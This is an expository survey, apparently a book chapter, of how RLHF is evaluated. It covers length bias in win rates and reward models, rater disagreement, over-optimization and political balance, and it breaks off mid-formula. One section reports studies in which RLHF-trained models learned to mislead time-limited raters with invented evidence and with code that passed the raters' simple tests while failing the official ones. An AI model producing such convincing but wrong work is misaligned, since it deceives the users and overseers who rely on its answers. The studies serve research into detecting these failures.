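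InstructGPT sometimes padded its answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved and several possible outcomes. The researchers describe this as excessive hedging, since the pumpkin would very likely explode. GPT-3 had written that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. A rater could reasonably prefer InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's and still think it poor.

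### InstructGPT's win rates

The InstructGPT results of early 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite them as the standard evidence that RLHF makes a model more helpful. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, and they preferred even the smallest one to the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

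Converting each win rate *w* into a difference in score helps show where the gain came from. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this difference as log(*w* / (1 − *w*)).

| InstructGPT compared with | Win rate | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 |
| The SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of tasks | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 |
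| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 |

A good prompt, without any training, closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Taken literally, the figures in the table put the SFT model slightly below GPT-3 with a prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues ranked it slightly above. The margins of error allow either order, so the two were probably close. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from getting GPT-3 to treat its input as an instruction, which either a prompt or SFT could do, and the other half, or somewhat more, came from reinforcement learning.

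These shares are approximate because the scores do not add up exactly. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which puts its score 0.86 below the SFT model's. InstructGPT's score is 1.01 above the SFT model's, so the total gap of 1.87 implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% of their direct comparisons.

The low scores of the FLAN and T0 models also show that the benefit of SFT depends on its data. Both collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These two kinds of task made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

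The only adjustment for length in the headline win rates was that raters were told to mark down rambling answers. The raters also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, so the win rates measure how helpful an answer looked to a third party.

### Helpfulness ratings at Anthropic

A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Because the workers wrote the requests themselves, they didn't have to guess what the user wanted, though someone paid to think of requests may not need the answers.

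They report the results in Elo points, a scale best known from chess. A model that leads another by *D* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward model score equal to about 174 Elo points.

Their baseline was a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if its prompt were full of example conversations with a good assistant, so it already had most of the benefit of such a prompt. They also used no SFT stage on human-written answers. The comparison is therefore a better test of what RLHF adds than InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over plain GPT-3, and raters clearly preferred the RLHF models.

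Raters preferred a later version still more. For this version, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons from their latest models about once a week and retrained on the enlarged dataset. To check that the improvement did not come only from having more data, they trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's data came entirely from the baseline model's answers, while the other's included answers from improved models. Raters preferred the second model, so comparing better answers helped even without more data.

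Raters also preferred the final model's answers to professional writers' answers about 57% of the time. The researchers warn that this may not represent performance on real tasks, and the figure alone does not show whether the preferred answers were more useful or just more detailed. Ratings depended a good deal on the rater, since crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Crowdworkers often chose answers with broken links, so high ratings do not guarantee accuracy.

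### How much of the gain is length

OpenAI tried to separate length from quality two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose original summaries, written by the posters, were 24 to 48 tokens long. The RLHF models still learned to write longer summaries within that limit, because raters liked them.

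The researchers then fitted a regression to the raters' choices. In the notation used earlier, it has the form

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ( *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*) + *c* · log(length of *a* / length of *b*) )

where *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*) are the strengths of the models that wrote the two summaries and *c* measures how much raters favour length. When the summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only the strengths matter. With this correction, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the largest RLHF model's summary to the Reddit author's own fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size.

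Some of that third was probably a real improvement. Raters also scored the summaries for coverage (how much of the post's important information they contained), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF model scored higher than the SFT model on all four, with the largest difference on coverage. It received the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the SFT model. A few extra words usually add information when a summary can have at most 48 tokens, but a chat assistant has no such limit and so has much more room for padding.

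Length played a larger part in the experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama-7B using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, a set of general questions with long answers, people compared the answers. In Stack, a set of technical questions, the answer with more upvotes counted as better. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a model was instructed to write both good and bad answers.

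To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − | *n* / *L* − 1 |

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *L* is a target length, such as 156 for WebGPT. The reward is highest when *n* equals *L*. As a further check, the researchers took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

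| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

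The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the last row of the table shows that the judges wanted more than extra words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition and other easy ways of adding length, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length may therefore produce real detail if something else prevents padding.

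The judges in this experiment were 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models. They may rate longer answers higher than people do, so the similar win rates do not establish that people would have found the two kinds of training equally good.

One result for Stack shows that preference training can improve answers without lengthening them. The researchers removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model and ran PPO again. Answers fell to an average of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, yet the judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The same method did not work on RLCD, where the new model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one, or on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The drop on WebGPT suggests that the original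 reward model had mostly learned to favor longer answers.

### Where the preference for length comes from

Models' answers get longer partly because developers train them on the average preferences of many raters. Lambert argues that average users prefer complete answers to terse ones, and that a long answer can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly.

Lambert compares how two checkpoints of Tülu 3 answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT checkpoint wrote four paragraphs. The DPO checkpoint wrote over one and a half times as much, with numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges. Lambert considers the information similar, but preference training seems to have added both information and padding. Only the DPO answer explains the central idea, that the method infers a reward function from pairwise comparisons,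 but its lists go beyond what the question asked.

Reward models can exaggerate what people like. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then compared reward models' scores for the old and new versions with the choices of other people, who didn't know which was which. When the edit made a summary longer, people preferred the new version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the same model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. The model was worse than people at recognising improvements that shortened a summary.

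Data from Singhal and colleagues suggest how this happens. In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model's confidence stayed low on most comparisons, even after several passes through the data, and was high mainly where people had chosen the longer answer. When it assigned high confidence to the wrong answer, that answer was usually the longer one.

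Developers have known for years that reward models favour longer answers, but they haven't eliminated this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward in models it describes as trained to have no length bias. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training towards others, because reward models rely on several superficial features that each carry some information about quality. A developer who penalises length might get shorter answers with more formatting or flattery. The same paper cites evidence that a constant length penalty can make models' reasoning collapse during reinforcement learning.

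Researchers and developers also use language models as judges because they cost less than human raters, but many of these judges favour length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares such judges with people in several languages, found an average gap of 4.7 percentage points. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, both released in 2024, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. When people considered two answers equally good but the judge picked one, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. People also favoured length, and in Hindi they chose the longer answer as more relevant in 85.6% of cases.

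Longer answers also tend to rank higher in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position. In one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in six-turn conversations the difference was 3.00 places. These are associations, and a longer medical answer may well cover more of what a patient or doctor needs to know.

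The amount of information in an answer can mislead a judge, regardless of the answer's length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests models that judge pairs of answers about a picture. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had mostly been choosing the more informative answer, whether or not it matched the picture.

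### Correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test on which models could once easily score higher by writing longer answers. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length by changing only the prompt. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

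Their correction resembles the one used for the Reddit summaries. For each model, they fit

P(model beats baseline) = σ( *q* + *c* · tanh(*d* / *s*) + *h* )

where *q* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before. The term *h* allows for instructions on which the model does unusually well or badly. Setting *d* to zero and averaging over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

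With this correction, the detailed answers won 51.6% of the time and the concise ones 41.9%. The concise answers may deserve part of their remaining disadvantage, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

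Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than people did, but Arena's voters may also prefer long answers.

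A simpler correction is to split the comparisons by length. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons and has the longer answer in 80% of them. It wins 65% when its answer is longer and 40% when its answer is shorter, which together give the overall figure:

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

Giving both cases equal weight produces

0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 40% = 52.5%

The model's lead over an even split has shrunk by three quarters, and what remains is uncertain. The model's answer is shorter in only 161 of the 805 comparisons, but these now count for half of the result. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the model may be no better than its rival.

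This length-balanced win rate assumes that the two groups of questions are otherwise alike, which they may not be. If the model tends to write shorter answers to harder questions, its 40% reflects the difficulty of those questions and not a penalty for brevity. The method is also easy to cheat. Someone could leave a few excellent answers at full length and cut all the others to a few characters. The excellent answers would then make up most of the "longer" group and determine half of the score. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, this kind of trick raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points but the regression-based one by only 8.5. The regression-based rate rose less because they had designed the regression to attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

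Arena has applied the regression approach to human votes since August 2024, under the name "style control". It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It estimates the effects of style and the strengths of the models together, then ranks the models by strength alone. Suppose a model beats a rival in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 0.41 in score. If the regression attributes 0.25 of that lead to style, 0.16 remains, and the adjusted win rate is 54%. The formatting terms matter because answers can differ in more than length. The DPO answer from Tülu 3, for example, also differed from the SFT answer in its lists and bold labels.

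### When the longer answer is better

All these corrections can discount useful information, since some answers are long because they contain more of what the user needs. If training teaches a model to mention altitude when someone asks about boiling eggs, its answers become both longer and better. A regression that uses only word count cannot distinguish that addition from irrelevant text of the same length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. In causal inference terms, length is a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the judge's preference. Setting the difference in length to zero removes the whole effect that passes through length, including the part due to useful information.

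Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to score summaries of news articles out of 7. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 on average and the official summary 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. Correcting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which removed four fifths of their advantage. The researchers then read 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13, the official summary had left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. So in at least some of these cases, raters were rewarding better content that was also longer.

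Lambert reports that Starling Beta, a chat model released in March 2024, rose 10 places on Arena after training with a reward model and PPO. Its answers became longer, but he thinks the extra length really helped the people rating them. He also notes that Meta's Llama 3 assistants did very well on Arena with more succinct answers than their rivals gave.

When judges favour length, the uncorrected win rate includes all the gains that come with longer answers, and the corrected one excludes almost all of them. The real improvement probably lies between the two. To narrow the range, researchers could show raters pairs of answers with the same information but different lengths, like the sentence and the padded page about eggs, to measure how much raters like length itself. They could also show pairs of equal length with different information, like the two pages, to measure whether raters notice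 what the additional words contain.

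## Answers that are right and answers that persuade

Raters can only reward accuracy that they recognise. They approve an answer if they judge it correct, meaning that its claims are true or its code works. Their judgement is usually right, but they can approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one when checking takes more time, knowledge or effort than they can give.

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve, known as the false positive rate. Then

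approval rate = *p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 55%. After training, it rises to 65%. If raters still approve correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the share of correct answers must have risen from 50% to about 83%. But accuracy may not have changed if raters still approve 70% of correct answers and the wrong ones have become convincing enough that raters now approve 60% of them. Both explanations fit the overall approval rate, so telling them apart requires knowing which answers are correct.

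Win rates have the same weakness. A rater who can't check either of two answers has to choose by visible features such as tone, fluency, length or apparent evidence. Collecting more comparisons makes the win rate more precise but no better as a measure of accuracy. Automatic judges can mislead in the same way. Two researchers pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that automatic scoring on TruthfulQA had overstated the gains of the team's RLHF models.

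### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. If each rater independently picks the group's favourite with probability *q*, two raters agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At 72.6% agreement, *q* is about 84%, so roughly one choice in six goes against the majority. In practice the disagreement is probably concentrated in the closest comparisons.

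Later studies found similar levels of agreement between raters. In *HREF* (2024), which covers 11 kinds of task, raters with university degrees agreed 67.0% of the time on average. Agreement depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), agreement was 0.72 on which of two answers was better and 0.84 on whether a single answer was acceptable. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of judgments about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness.

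Random disagreement does less harm than one might expect from these figures, because it tends to cancel out over many comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on labels from a larger reward model, then repeated the training with random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gains from additional comparisons still followed much the same curve.

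High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, because errors they share don't cancel out. If nine raters in ten prefer the same confident falsehood, two raters picked at random agree 82% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the falsehood higher.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for one such shared error. They first had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error, while other crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less.

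They then gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
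| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, but only about a tenth for assertive ones. A model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would learn to associate an assertive tone with accuracy.

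The researchers' own rates are rough. Their 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, or about 60 for each, so the 24.6% has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But neither problem could easily explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Crowdworkers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different one. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these irrelevant answers, although the mismatch did not make them any less true.

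This study provides less clear evidence on whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than models from Cohere whose answers received similar quality scores. But the models also differed in size, pretraining and data, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Training a model against raters who lack time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and approval before and after training, using two tasks for which they already had the correct answers.

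The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model built on Llama 2 7B picked an option and argued for it. Raters saw the passage, the options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Reading the passage at ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes.

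The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A model built on Deepseek-Coder 7B wrote the programs, and each counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers trained them, removed those who did badly in practice rounds, and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters were not told which model had written an answer. Each model answered 250 questions per task.

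The researchers trained both models with SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

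| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Approval rate | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

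With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the result. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

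The raters' comments suggest that training made the models' errors harder to spot. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the earlier one often produced irrelevant quotations or argued for one option and ended up defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked plausible. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led raters to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the rater find the error.

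The researchers also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The study tested only 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, and only with yes-or-no verdicts. It did not vary the raters' time or skill, so it can't show how much more time or skill would have helped. Only the Arena setting used a reward model trained on human comparisons, as RLHF normally does.

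### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to reproduce that setting in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* At first they succeeded, and with the original code the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, so they examined the code.

The code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. Training could therefore still teach a model to sound convincing, but rarely to answer correctly.

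They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the story text, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

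Wen's team replies in the LessWrong version of the critique that many developers have to shorten texts to save compute. The team also says it deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. The second point is partly convincing, since people do approve answers without reading the source. But the 2024 paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as ordinary RLHF.

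Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. The programming result is also less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

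Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests. Training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot detect errors and the model has little chance of being right. When the model had the information it needed, training against a general preference reward greatly improved its accuracy. It is still unclear what happens when a capable model could answer correctly with effort but could more easily bluff.

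### Over-optimization

Wen and colleagues studied the gap between raters' judgments and the truth. There is also a gap between raters' judgments and the scores of the reward model trained to predict them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training exploits this second gap.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because the experiment needed too many ratings to collect from people. The researchers treated this model's score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality of an answer. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both the smaller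 models' scores and the gold score.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let the distance *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (α − γ · log *d*)

with the starting model's score set to zero. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The number α describes the gain per unit of distance early on, and γ how quickly that gain wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/γ − 1), where the gold score is γ · *d*. The score is back to zero at *d* = exp(α/γ).

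Take α = 1 and γ = 0.4, and suppose for simplicity that the smaller reward model's score equals *d*:

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Reward model's score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

A developer who looked only at the third column would think the model was steadily improving, even after it had become worse than it was at the start.

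Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later extended these findings to DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula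 fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the results, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence from the starting model. Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only up to a limit set by the number of comparisons, and that limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only about a quarter. Their experiments fitted this pattern closely for *M* between 600 and 300,000, but they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and reranked or reweighted sampled answers without training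 a language model by reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments can reveal the raters' own errors, because each uses its judge's preferences as the standard of truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. A model could reach the peak gold score and still have learned to mislead people.

### What might help

Developers can keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons, as Anthropic did. If α and γ stay the same in each round, the formula predicts a large benefit. In the example above, one round of distance 8 gives a gold score of 1.35, while two rounds of distance 4 give 3.56. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. Combining several reward models can also reduce over-optimization. Both methods bring the reward model closer to its raters' judgments, so neither corrects an error that the raters share.

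Better raters could correct some of those errors. Hosking and colleagues found far more factual mistakes than their crowdworkers did, and recommend a trained and well-paid pool of raters. But experts can disagree too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), the researchers and hired experts scored answers from 1 to 5 with a rubric, a model answer and half an hour of training. Pairs of raters gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues' raters were also experienced and screened, but the trained models' answers still misled them.

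More time should help when raters can find the evidence they need. QuALITY's answer key, for instance, comes from the combined judgments of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But no experiment covered here had the same raters judge the same answers with different amounts of time, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra time is expensive across tens of thousands of comparisons, and it won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to check a claim.

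Another approach is to give raters assistance, such as a second model that criticises the answer, two models that debate it, or tools that break a problem into parts. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Raters in their own programming experiment could run code, a strong form of assistance, but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model's training because the tests they wrote were too simple. A probe, an automatic detector that detects signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the programming model from this study.

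Rewarding checkable facts has the most direct evidence, since accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself. But the check has to be thorough. Their original programming reward was also automatic, and training on it produced programs that passed two easy tests without solving the problem. The reward also improves only what it covers. On the reading task, it depended only on the chosen option, and the models' explanations stayed unconvincing and often left raters unsure. For much of what people ask an assistant, such as advice or a summary of a disputed subject, no program can decide whether the answer is right.

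## Political balance: neutral wording and equal treatment

Many political questions have no agreed answer to check a model against, so developers aim for balance instead. Fu and his co-authors credited RLHF with producing it, but they were describing how single answers read. People who study political bias in models measure several different things:

- Neutrality means that the wording of an answer takes no side.
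- Even-handedness means that the model gives opposing requests help of equal depth and quality. Judging it takes at least two answers.
- An answer mentions opposing views if it includes counterarguments or qualifications, even if it goes on to take a side.
- A forced-choice lean is the side a model picks on average when it has to choose between fixed options, such as "agree" and "disagree".
- Social stereotyping means linking groups of people, such as women or Muslims, with particular traits or roles.

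A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, and another asks for one against it.

| How the model responds | Neutral wording | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes two equally strong, one-sided essays | No | Yes | No |
| Tells both users that the issue is complex and opinions differ | Yes | Yes, but neither user gets an essay | Barely |
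| Writes a strong essay in favour, and a survey of both sides for the user who wanted one against | Only in the survey | No | Only in the survey |

In the last case, the user who wanted an essay against a higher minimum wage gets a neutral answer, and the unfairness is visible only to someone who compares the two answers. Any of these models might also choose "agree" on a questionnaire that asked whether the minimum wage should rise. None of these results would show whether the model assumes that nurses are women.

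### Stereotypes

InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of stereotyping. Winogender uses sentences with an occupation and a pronoun to test whether a model links certain jobs with men or women. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two versions of a sentence, using the entropy

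*H* = −*q* · log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) · log₂(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share that goes to one version. An even split gives 1 bit, which counts as unbiased, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits. But the result is also 0.47 if the 90% goes to the less stereotyped sentence. A model that becomes more confident in general therefore looks more biased, and the researchers noted that their trained models did seem more certain whether or not their choices were stereotyped.

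Li and colleagues found that their small models agreed more with stereotypes, but this result has a similar weakness, since the increase may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. We can learn little about politics from either result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models towards the typical survey answers of Democrats or Republicans, then tested them on three social bias benchmarks. The scores did not consistently change with the political shift.

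### Neutral wording before and after training

The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns wording. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the instruct version, which Meta trained as an assistant. The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments on each side. Tam judged its text neutral on every prompt.

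Switching from continuing text to answering questions explains some of this contrast. The base model completed "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as the civil liberties group's own website might. That is a reasonable prediction of web text and doesn't show that the model has a political preference.

Llama 3.1 was also trained without reinforcement learning. Meta used several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best ones for training) and DPO. Tam's comparison therefore shows the combined effect of these methods but can't show which one produced the neutral style.

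Tam also compared the two models' internal activity. An earlier study had trained a linear probe on such activity to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. The probe's weights define a direction *w*, and the partisan score of a text is

*s* = *h* · *w*

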